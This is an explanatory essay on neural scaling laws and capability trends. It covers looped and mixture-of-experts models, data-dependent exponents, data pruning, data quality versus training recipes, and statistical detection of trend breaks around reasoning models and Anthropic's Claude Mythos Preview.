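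Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, instead compared looped and ordinary models of equal depth and computation, and found that looping raised the loss at every budget. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes did as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion. At about 20 times the largest budget in their main experiment, the four-pass model's loss was still 0.061 higher than the ordinary model's, within the range they had seen in smaller runs.

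Schwethelm and colleagues fitted a separate formula to each design, and their published coefficients imply a compute exponent of about 0.143 for the model with eight passes and 0.129 for the ordinary one. The eight-pass model had the steeper curve but the worst loss at every budget. As with AdamW and Muon, the steeper slope probably comes from a higher fitted floor (1.69 compared with 1.56). They warn against comparing exponents from these separate fits.

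Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that a looped model with two passes beat the ordinary Transformer at equal compute. They chose the best model size for each design and applied the boundary operator before the coda as well as between passes. They also made their models deeper as budgets grew, whereas Schwethelm and colleagues kept the depth at 20 layers in their main experiment. This fixed depth could explain why Schwethelm and colleagues saw no growing gain, since the operator's growing advantage disappeared when Chen and colleagues increased only width.

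*SMELT* (2026) avoids the trade-off between parameters and compute by looping a mixture-of-experts model. It runs the middle half of the layers twice, makes the layers narrower to offset the extra computation, and adds experts to restore the total number of parameters. The looped and unlooped models also need the same amount of memory to keep track of earlier text. Looping saved 7 to 10 per cent of the compute at 10^20 FLOP and 15 to 18 per cent at 10^21.

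The exponent rose by 5.5 per cent, from 0.237 to 0.250, which is close to Chen and colleagues' figure for growth. The evidence for a change in slope is weaker, though. *SMELT* fits a separate floor to each design, and the looped model's slightly higher floor makes its curve look a little steeper. At 10^22 FLOP, beyond the range of the runs, two of the three intervals extend from no saving to a saving of about half.

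| Study | What the comparison holds equal | Result for looping |
|---|---|---|
| Prairie and colleagues | Parameters and data | Lower loss, using more compute |
| Schwethelm and colleagues | Depth and compute | Higher loss |
| Chen and colleagues | Compute, with the best size for each design | About the same as the operator alone |
| *SMELT* | Compute, total parameters and memory | A saving that seems to grow |

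Later work doesn't suggest that looping saves much compute in dense models. *Truncate or Not?* (2026), based on nearly 600 runs, found that two loops work best when model size is free to vary. The two-loop model beat the best ordinary model while using 27 per cent fewer parameters but 8 per cent more compute. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) compared seven ways of looping and found that looping the middle layers was most efficient in runs with less compute, while looping the whole network could reach a lower loss when compute was plentiful.

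Looping may help more when text is scarce. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten epochs on the same 100 million tokens, and the best number of passes through the looped layers rose from about one at the smallest compute budget to about seven at the largest. By adding passes, they matched the best loss they could get by enlarging the model, with 2.2 times less compute. They think this is because a model uses its stored parameters to memorize repeated text, and extra passes add no parameters. On text that wasn't repeated, the best number of passes stayed between one and two at every budget.

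### Can a repair steepen the curve?

A steeper scaling curve does not by itself mark a new paradigm. Rescaling a running total and adding an earlier output to it can steepen the curve, as can copying layers partway through training, but these changes leave most of the Transformer as it was. Similar methods were also in use before Chen and colleagues measured their effect on the exponent. Other models rescaled the total or added back earlier outputs, and researchers had been using small trained networks to start larger ones since 2015. Chen and colleagues made a valuable contribution by combining these methods, tuning them carefully and testing them across budgets.

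A defender of the slope criterion could require a minimum increase in the exponent, perhaps 15 per cent. That would exclude growth, the boundary operator and probably mixture-of-experts, while keeping the Transformer. But it would admit Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and text, which steepens the curve by much more than 15 per cent in very large runs. By setting a threshold, the defender would also give up the idea that any change in slope is a different kind of progress from a constant gain.

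Mixture-of-experts also poses a problem for the slope criterion. Researchers had placed a layer of experts between LSTM layers by 2017, five years before Clark and colleagues measured how the benefit scales with model size. By the slope criterion, their result would have made the idea ordinary engineering at best, and Krajewski and colleagues' result two years later would have made it a fundamental insight. The later group did refine the experts, but much of the reversal came from training larger models on more text. An idea's originality shouldn't depend on how much text researchers use to test it.

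## Better training data, and what sets the exponent

Before anyone reported modified Transformers with steeper curves, the best evidence suggested that changing the model couldn't alter the exponent. The task or the data would set the exponent, and a better model would only lower the curve. If so, nearly all AI research would count as engineering under the slope criterion, and getting a steeper curve would require changing the data.

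### Different models, same slope

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured how error falls as training sets grow in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The experiments used about 50 years of processing time on graphics chips. They looked for the best model size for each amount of data, so the exponents describe the benefit of more data, not more compute.

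For predicting words, two-layer and four-layer LSTMs and another recurrent design all had exponents within about 1 per cent of 0.066. In speech recognition, two quite different designs shared an exponent of about 0.30. For predicting characters, switching from SGD to Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, lowered the error by about 5 per cent but moved the exponent only from 0.0936 to 0.0954. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better models and optimizers shift the curve without changing its slope. They had "yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent", and suggested looking at ways of handling data, such as filtering.

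Predicting words has an exponent of 0.066, so halving the error takes about 39,000 times as much data. At an exponent of 0.5, the lower of the two values that theory suggested for the best case, it would take four times as much.

But the evidence was narrower than the conclusion. All the language models were recurrent, so the study did not test the Transformer, the apparent exception. Adam's exponent was 2 per cent higher than SGD's, which Hestness and colleagues treated as no change. Chen and colleagues later counted a rise of about 2 per cent in the exponent against compute as an improvement.

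Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, found much the same in translation, using up to 512 million English-German sentence pairs. They compared two kinds of Transformer with a hybrid that used a Transformer to process the English and an LSTM to generate the German. A single exponent of about 0.28 fitted all three. By their coefficients, the hybrid needed only about 1.08 times as much data as the baseline Transformer when data were scarce. The shared exponent is compatible with the LSTM's shallower slope in other experiments, because half of the hybrid was still a Transformer. Fitting one exponent to all three designs could also have hidden a small difference.

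Filtering didn't change the slope either. One filter discarded about 60 per cent of a noisy collection of web translations. By the published coefficients, each remaining pair was worth about 1.8 unfiltered ones but took 2.5 raw pairs to produce. The filter therefore saved training compute but used more raw data.

Back-translation, in which a second model translates German text into English to create extra training pairs, did change the slope. The exponent for these pairs was only 0.19, so halving the loss would take about 38 times as much back-translated data, compared with 12 times as much ordinary data. Random errors that Bansal and colleagues added to clean text did not change the slope. They point out that a back-translation model makes systematic errors, for example on subjects missing from its own training data. A larger back-translation model lowered the curve but left the exponent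 at 0.19.

### An exponent from the dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, explain the exponent by the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Photographs of a chair on a turntable may have millions of pixels, but if only the angle changes, one number is enough to describe each picture. Real data vary in many more ways. The intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of these that matter for the task, and it leads to an exponent in four steps:

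1. Picture the data as filling a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The model divides this into small cubes with sides of length s, which takes 1/s^d of them. If each small cube needs a fixed number of parameters, the model size N is proportional to s^(−d), so s is proportional to N^(−1/d).
2. Inside each small cube, the model approximates the correct answer with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. If the correct answer varies smoothly, the error is proportional to s².
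3. Squaring the error gives a loss proportional to s⁴. The usual loss for language models behaves the same way above its floor.
4. Substituting for s gives a loss above the floor proportional to N^(−4/d).

The exponent for model size is therefore 4/d. With 8 dimensions it is 0.5, so quadrupling the parameters halves the loss. With 80 dimensions it is 0.05.

This would explain why different designs share an exponent, since the dimension depends mostly on the data and the task. But Sharma and Kaplan allow for exceptions. A network that described the same data with fewer dimensions would have a steeper curve. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the slope criterion, because finding a simpler description of the world is close to what people usually mean by an insight.

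The theory worked well when one network generated artificial data for another to learn, which let Sharma and Kaplan control the dimension. It did worse on language. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.076 for model size, which implies about 53 dimensions, but the measured dimension was at least 90, which predicts an exponent of 0.044 or less. Sharma and Kaplan treat 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, so this result doesn't contradict the theory, but the limit is a weak prediction because the observed exponent is at least 70 per cent higher.

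In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) tested which features of the data affect the exponent. Adding random noise to photographs strongly affected the exponent for dataset size. Merging the image categories into broader ones changed the model's performance but not the exponent. For images, the exponent seems to depend more on the inputs than on the categories the model has to recognize. In translation, however, noise in the input sentences did not change the exponent.

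Bahri and colleagues also report that when a small model has plenty of data, its loss approaches that model's limit with an exponent of 1, whatever the architecture or dataset. A researcher who subtracted that limit and measured the slope there would get a steep exponent that had nothing to do with the method.

### An exponent from the frequency of skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from skills instead of dimensions, treating a model's knowledge as many separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list, each of which the model either has or lacks. Suppose the kth most common skill is useful with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and the model learns the most common skills first. Once the model has learned n skills, its loss above the floor depends on the total frequency of the remaining skills, which falls as n^(−α).

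If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the exponent for model size is α. If every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, rare skills need much more text. The number of skills learned from D examples is then proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the exponent for data is α/(α+1). *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) had derived the same formula from an even simpler model, but warned that it might not hold outside that model.

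Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks, and networks learned it roughly as the theory predicts. The theory is harder to test on real text. The Pythia models had an exponent of 0.083 for model size, so skill frequencies should fall with a power of about 1.08. To estimate that power, Michaud and colleagues grouped correct predictions by the smallest Pythia model according to how training on them would adjust its parameters. Group sizes fell with a power of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. They call this roughly compatible with the theory, but a power of 1.24 implies an exponent of 0.24, nearly three times the measured one. The uncertainty is too large for the test to distinguish slow scaling from fast.

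Even if the text fixes the frequencies of skills, the exponent may still depend on how a model learns them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the exponent for training steps is α/(α+1) if the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its rarity, an assumption that makes sense only with SGD. The exponent is α if the model learns skills one after another and each takes the same time. With Pythia's value of α, these are 0.077 and 0.083. This 8 per cent difference is larger than the rise that Chen and colleagues got from growing a model during training, so a theory based on the data can still accommodate the small changes in slope reported for new methods.

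Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that some skills may depend on others, which would change the order in which models learn them. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

### How feature learning can steepen the curve

Ramani and Jain's toy model of learning uses random features that never change during training, but real networks adapt their features to the task. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) found that networks that adapt their features have substantially different compute exponents from those the fixed-feature theory predicts.

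*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) explains the difference with a model simple enough to solve mathematically. A number β measures how well the starting features suit the task, and is lower for harder tasks. With fixed features, the loss falls with training time t as t^(−β). If the network can adapt its features and β is below 1, the exponent rises from β to 2β/(1+β). An exponent of 0.5 becomes 0.67, and one of 0.1 nearly doubles to 0.18.

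On these hard tasks, the network strengthens its useful features throughout training, so its advantage over a network with fixed features keeps growing. When β is above 1, adapting the features lowers the loss but doesn't change the exponent.

These predictions closely matched the results for small networks learning artificial functions and for networks learning to recognize handwritten digits. On a set of small photographs, the curve eventually became even steeper than predicted. Bordelon and colleagues think most real tasks count as hard. But their theory assumes plain SGD and squared error, and language models are trained differently. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how theories of scaling apply to them.

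Learning features from data, instead of having people design them, is one of the central ideas of modern AI. By the slope criterion, it would count as a new paradigm on hard tasks but only as engineering on easy ones. A less profound change can also steepen the curve. In *Power-law Scaling to Assist with Key Challenges in Artificial Intelligence*, Meir, Sardi and colleagues (2022) showed each handwritten digit to a network only once and found that the exponent for data rose as they added layers.

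### Can pruning beat a power law?

A small exponent suggests that most new examples repeat what a model already knows. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked whether developers could do better by discarding the redundant ones. They began with a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary. Its error is inversely proportional to the number of training examples when they are chosen at random, but at first falls much faster when it learns only from the hardest examples, those closest to the correct boundary.

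If the developer always keeps the same fraction of the examples, the curve returns to its original slope and the method gives only a constant-factor gain. To keep beating the power law, the developer has to keep a smaller fraction as the collection grows, and the error can then fall exponentially. (With a small collection, it is better to keep the easy examples, which teach the basics.) The slope criterion would therefore classify the same scoring method as engineering if the cut-off is fixed, and as a fundamental insight if the cut-off gets stricter as the collection grows.

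Sorscher and colleagues also saw faster-than-power-law improvement in image classifiers. But most of the ten existing scoring methods they tested worked poorly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the best needed a lot of compute and a label for every image. They developed a method that needed less compute and no labels, and it performed about as well as the best of these.

Their curves count only the examples that remain after pruning. If a collection grows tenfold while the fraction kept falls by half, the training set grows only fivefold. Pruning helps a developer who is short of compute but not one who is running out of text.

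Later work has cast doubt on the hope of exponential improvement. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score individual examples generally fail when they keep 30 per cent of the data or less, with most doing worse than random selection. Exponential improvement requires keeping ever smaller fractions of the data, so these methods can't deliver it. Pruning can still be useful. According to *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), Marion and colleagues removed up to 70 per cent of a language model's training data while keeping its main performance, which reduces the data about threefold at most.

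Ari Morcos, a senior researcher on the 2022 study, now runs DatologyAI, which sells data curation. His *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier* (2026) promotes better data as a way to improve models without buying more compute. This is a more modest promise than exponential improvement, although a multiplier can also grow with scale. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) still describe the effect of data quality on scaling laws as poorly understood. They trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of a dataset to study it.

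### Why losses on different data are hard to compare

Researchers can fairly compare two methods trained on the same text by their losses on held-out text. If the training text differs, they also have to decide what to test on. If they test each model on its own kind of text, a model trained on repetitive legal contracts will probably have a lower loss than one trained on novels, because contracts are easier to predict. The two kinds of text also have different loss floors, so even the exponents are hard to compare.

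Testing both models on the same text removes that problem but favours whichever model trained on similar material. Benchmarks come closer to measuring what people want from a model, but their scores have a ceiling and needn't follow a power law, so they give no single exponent to compare.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) uses benchmarks to separate the effect of data from the effects of model design and training methods. It takes one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes, which differ in architecture, optimizer and training settings, run from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo-2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a carefully filtered selection from a far larger part of the web.

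They trained combinations of these with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, looking for the best model size each time, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, the better data was worth 12.0 times more compute and the better recipes 3.7 times more.

To see whether the benefit of better recipes depended on better data, Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. A formula that added a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset accounted for 88 per cent of the variance in scores. Most recipes therefore seem to help by a similar amount whatever the data. The remaining 12 per cent includes random variation, since they trained each combination only once.

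But the compute savings don't simply multiply. Multiplying gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44-fold, while Patel and Han's direct comparison of the oldest pair with the newest gives 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Gains in test scores can add up even when the corresponding compute savings overlap.

Patel and Han warn that the balance could be different in larger models. Chinchilla used about 60,000 times more compute than their largest runs. A small model has little room for useless information, so careful selection helps it a lot, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering would also leave so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times. Many recipe changes were also meant to keep large runs stable or fit them in memory, which hardly matters at 10^19 FLOP.

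The choice of benchmark also matters. The Pile, which includes program code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because their tests consist of ordinary English questions, and they expect coding tests would give very different results. The 2021 recipe, NeoX, scored below GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP but had a lower loss on one of the datasets. Patel and Han also tuned little besides the learning rate, and say the uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars.

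Gundlach and colleagues instead attribute most progress to a few changes whose benefits grow with compute, but each study could easily have missed the other's main finding. Gundlach and colleagues compared losses on the same text, so their experiments couldn't measure the value of better data. Patel and Han's runs were too small to show much of a gain that grows with compute. Neither study shows how much data and recipes contribute in the largest models.

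### Millidge's argument

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued from experience in the field that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from data. Forecasters often use the term for any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, which hides the contribution of data. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 Chinese model that is far better than Meta's 2023 model Llama 2, although their architecture and training setup are practically identical. But Qwen3's dataset was also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality.

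Millidge compares the change to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. If so, part of the measured progress comes from choosing training data to suit the tests.

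Millidge offered no detailed evidence and called the argument "theoretically just vibes", but proposed testing it by training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute. Patel and Han ran a very similar experiment a year later, and the results from their small models support the prediction. Epoch AI also thinks that most software progress might come from data quality, and that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer.

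### Do better data count as an insight?

*We run out of data in 2028-2031* replies briefly to Millidge's claim: "Yep. Still counts though." Better data do count as progress, but much of it comes from money and labour. Millidge notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Paying thousands of experts to write questions and worked answers can greatly improve a model without anyone learning anything new about intelligence.

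Other improvements do involve ideas. Some modern datasets rely on a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model, and Sorscher and colleagues showed that which examples are best to keep depends on how many are available. The slope criterion does little to separate such ideas from paid labour, because changing the data often makes the exponents incomparable.

Where researchers can compare exponents, the exponents don't match how useful the methods are. Back-translation has a worse exponent than ordinary data, but translation researchers commonly use it because it supplies training pairs they wouldn't otherwise have. If noise in photographs changes the exponent, a company could change it by buying better cameras.

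## Breaks in the capability trend: reasoning models in 2024, Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Nearly all the scaling exponents measured so far come from models much smaller than the ones people use. AI companies rarely publish scaling curves for their largest models, and they change the data, the training recipe and the budget from one release to the next. Outsiders therefore plot capability scores against release dates and look for bends. They found a clear one in 2024, when developers began training models to reason before answering, and a disputed one in 2026, starting with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Either bend could reflect a new paradigm, but capability scores can start rising faster over time even if they don't rise faster with compute.

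### Why a trend can bend

Suppose a capability score rises by s points whenever effective compute grows tenfold. The trend rate, in points per year, is then

trend rate = s × (yearly growth in log compute + yearly growth in log efficiency)

with logarithms to base 10. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, as in the Epoch AI estimates behind earlier calculations, the two terms are 0.60 and 0.48. A score that rises by 8.3 points a year then has an s of about 7.7.

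The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best models gained 8.3 points a year on its index before spring 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The table shows how much each part of the formula would have to change to explain this speedup on its own.

| Single cause | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training compute | 4-fold | 33-fold |
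| Yearly growth in efficiency | 3-fold | 25-fold |
| Points per tenfold increase in effective compute (s) | 7.7 | 14.3 |

A steeper scaling curve would affect the trend through s. If the score rises steadily as the logarithm of the loss above its floor falls, s is proportional to the exponent, which would have to rise from 0.050 to about 0.093 to account for the break. None of the architecture changes in the earlier cases raised the exponent that much. Gundlach and colleagues' Transformer had an exponent 39 per cent higher than their LSTM's, which would lift a trend of 8.3 points a year to 11.6. The 5 per cent rise that Chen and colleagues got from growing a model during training would lift it to 8.7, a change too small to detect in a couple of dozen scattered scores. So the exponent changes that researchers have measured are mostly too small to explain the bends that outsiders can see, or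 to show up as bends themselves.

A trend can steepen even when no developer has sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes this effect in company revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total revenue growth moved towards tenfold as Anthropic's share increased. A chart of the best score from any company can also steepen when a fast-improving developer overtakes a slower one.

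### How the index works

Benchmarks differ in difficulty, and no single benchmark is useful for long. An easy one can't separate today's models, and a hard one gives every older model a score near zero. The ECI gets around this with item response theory, a method for comparing people who have taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for an index of mathematics tests that uses the same approach. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is

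σ(a_j·(θ_i − b_j))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The model's ability is θ, the question's difficulty is b, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values that best match all the known results at once. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests together.

If a is 1 and b is 0, a model with an ability of 0 gets the question right 50 per cent of the time. Abilities of 1, 2 and 3 give 73, 88 and 95 per cent. A model series that gains one unit of ability a year would therefore seem to slow down on a chart of percentages, even though its ability rises steadily.

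Whether a trend looks bent depends on the scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but this choice doesn't affect whether the trend is straight, because changing the zero point or the unit size can't bend a straight line. The assumption of an S-shaped curve matters more. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale more than others, which could bend a straight trend without changing the order of the models.

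The scores also change when Epoch AI adds results and refits the formula. In its data from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead, at 153.3 to 153.1. Shifts of a point or two have little effect on a trend over several years, but they matter a good deal in judging whether the latest model is above the trend line.

### Looking for the break

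The figures 8.3 and 15.5 come from 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI kept only the 17 that had set a record on release, then fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. It tried 5,000 dates for the break, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors.

Two joined lines will always fit at least as well as one, because they have two more adjustable numbers. Epoch AI therefore compared the fits using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalize extra numbers. AIC favoured the break by about 13 to 1 and BIC by about 6 to 1. When Epoch AI drew 2,000 random resamples of the 17 record-setters, AIC favoured the broken line in 90 per cent of them and BIC in about 80 per cent. This is decent evidence for a break, but it slightly overstates the case, because the criteria count the break date as only one extra number even though it was chosen from thousands of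 possibilities, any of which might have fit by chance.

The size and timing of the break are much less certain than its existence. The 90 per cent interval runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speedup and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

That second interval is hard to reconcile with reasoning models causing the break, because OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The mismatch probably arises because the first method requires the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as faster progress, lines that must meet can fit the jump only by changing slope early. In Epoch AI's later fit, which allows a gap, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the other line in September 2024. Extended backwards, it would meet the other line in February 2024. The first method would therefore place the break around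 April even if nothing had changed until the autumn.

Epoch AI also acknowledged that it had compared the broken line only with a single straight line. Progress might instead have been speeding up smoothly, in which case there would be no specific date when the trend broke.

### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a broader test, fitting eight types of trend: a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line with at most one bend, and five smooth curves that accelerate at different rates. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date.

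A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data that hadn't been used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's prediction errors for later models. Then it added one more model and repeated the test. This method, called expanding-window validation, mimics forecasting with only the data available at the time. Epoch AI decided in advance that its main measure would be errors over the following six months. It also checked whether dropping observations changed which curve did best.

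It also prepared the data in four ways. In one, it drew straight lines between successive records so that companies wouldn't seem to be making faster progress just because they released models more often.

Epoch AI applied this analysis to four measures: the ECI, the mathematics index, an index built from WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems), and the time horizon developed by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-5 had one of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025.

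Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the first three measures. Reasoning models had both a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times as fast as that of other models. But several smooth accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The separate lines also had some advantage because people had already labeled which models were reasoning models.

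A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. Models on WeirdML get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that developers haven't targeted in recent training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a break. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. If the acceleration is confined to such tasks, it is a real and valuable improvement but not a general increase in the rate of progress.

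In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the comparison. Scores rose by 6 points a year across the ten record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. They rose by 14 points a year across the thirteen record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, which was released in June 2026. By then the faster trend had lasted almost two years.

### The time-horizon trend

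The choice of scale and tasks can affect whether METR's time-horizon measure shows a break. Epoch AI fits straight lines to the logarithm of the time horizon. On that scale, going from 5 minutes to 10 counts as much as going from 5 hours to 10, and a steady doubling time gives a straight line. Plotted in minutes, the same record curves sharply upwards from the start, so anyone could find an acceleration at almost any date.

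On a logarithmic scale, Epoch AI found a break in October 2024, after which the trend was 40 per cent faster. A later post, *METR Time Horizons*, reports a much larger change, from about threefold growth a year before 2024 to tenfold afterwards, which roughly doubles the rate on the same scale. Between the two analyses, METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, which raised its estimates of recent progress. Long tasks are also the hardest to measure. The estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 4.8 hours, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20.

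The post predicted that the faster growth would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. Amodei's account of reasoning training as a new thing to scale implies the same. By November 2026, the ECI showed no sign of this slowdown.

### What was reasoning training worth?

In 2025 Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that reasoning training was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute. If that is right, it was one of the largest single gains on record, similar in size to the biggest multipliers Amodei has described.

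Comparing DeepSeek's V3 with its reasoning version, R1, gives a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and R1 about 4.0 × 10^24, or 18 per cent more. In the September 2026 data, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. Models without reasoning training were gaining 6.4 points a year on Epoch AI's fitted line. If their effective compute grew 12-fold a year, each tenfold increase added about 5.9 points. At that rate, the 6.6-point gap between V3 and R1 corresponds to about 13 times as much effective compute, or about 7 times at the earlier fit's 7.7 points per tenfold increase. Both figures are near Ho and Berg's, though each model's score could easily be off by two points or more.

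The multiplier depends on the test, as it did with InstructGPT. The gain was much smaller on METR's tasks, where V3 had a time horizon of 18 minutes and R1 had one of 27 minutes. That difference equals about four months of progress at the old rate, and the margins of error overlap heavily.

A multiplier based on training compute also leaves out the compute a reasoning model uses when it answers. Suppose V3 answers a question in 500 tokens and R1 writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer of the same length. A model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, and both models have 37 billion active parameters, so an answer takes about 4 × 10^13 operations from V3 and nearly 8 × 10^14 from R1. After five billion answers, R1's extra operations would exceed the compute used to train V3. The extra compute is well worth it for a customer who asks one hard question,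 but it may not be for a company that answers billions of easy ones.

There is no neutral way to account for the extra computation R1 uses to answer each question. Researchers could give V3 the same amount by letting it try each problem twenty times and taking the most common answer, which would probably shrink R1's advantage. Or they could limit both models to 500 tokens, which would keep R1 from using much of what it learned in training. The compute-equivalent gain depends on how a developer divides computation between training and answering, and an exponent measured against training compute leaves out the second.

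The gain grew over time. The gap between Epoch AI's two trend lines widened from 4.7 points in September 2024 to 8.3 in February 2025, which by the same rough conversion is a rise from about 6-fold to about 25-fold. But developers were also learning how to do reasoning training and spending more on it in those months, so release dates can't show whether the gain also depends on the size of the underlying model.

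A one-off tenfold gain doesn't explain the whole break either, because it would raise the line by 6 to 8 points without changing its slope. To keep scores rising 8 points a year faster than the old trend for two years, developers had to find the equivalent of another tenfold gain or more each year, from bigger reinforcement-learning budgets, better training problems and longer answers. Since scores in reinforcement learning tend to level off for any one method, successive improvements are a more likely explanation than a single curve with a better exponent.

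### A bend at Claude Mythos Preview

Epoch AI published its first break in the capability trend more than a year after the change occurred. Anthropic tried to detect the next one as it happened. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI systems that could compress two years of progress in AI research into one, so it needed a way to tell whether progress had sped up.

Its method appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to selected partners because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. Anthropic built its own version of the ECI, the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the benchmarks are internal. Few tests link the two sets, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable.

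Anthropic took the Claude models that had each set a new company record, fitted one line before a chosen break and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three previous models marked the break.

Most of that spread is arithmetic. In its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put the earlier trend at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it, about five months ahead of schedule. If the later line starts on the old trend and ends at Mythos Preview, T years afterwards, the slope ratio is

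1 + 5.8/(13.6·T)

The ratio is about 1.9 if the break comes six months before Mythos Preview and about 3.6 if it comes two months before. The model's lead is the same in both cases, but it implies a faster rate when it builds up over a shorter period, so the larger ratio isn't evidence of a larger acceleration.

An error in one score has a similar effect. If Mythos Preview's true score were 3 points lower, the same two breaks would give ratios of 1.4 and 2.2. Anthropic says the error bars on this score are quite large, because most of the benchmarks used to calculate it had become too easy for the model. It recalculated the index 100 times, each time using a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks, and named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

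Anthropic also checked whether its method would have raised false alarms. A company that tests for a break after every release will eventually find one, since some models will land above the trend line. For each earlier release, Anthropic refitted the index with only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a turning point when it was released. It concluded that the trajectory had bent upwards in the period leading to Mythos Preview, but did not know whether the bend would continue.

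### Anthropic's case against crediting AI

If AI systems had caused the bend, Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold. It gave four reasons to think they hadn't.

Anthropic's most direct reason was that it could identify the advances responsible. It interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic said this was also the reason it could least support in public, because the details were commercially sensitive. If there was a method with a steeper scaling curve, it would be among these advances, but Anthropic did not say what kind of gains they were.

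The bend also couldn't show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute, because any AI assistance in building it came from earlier, weaker models. Early reports that it had made major research discoveries on its own had turned out to be overstated when examined. In some cases, it had reliably carried out an idea that a person had specified.

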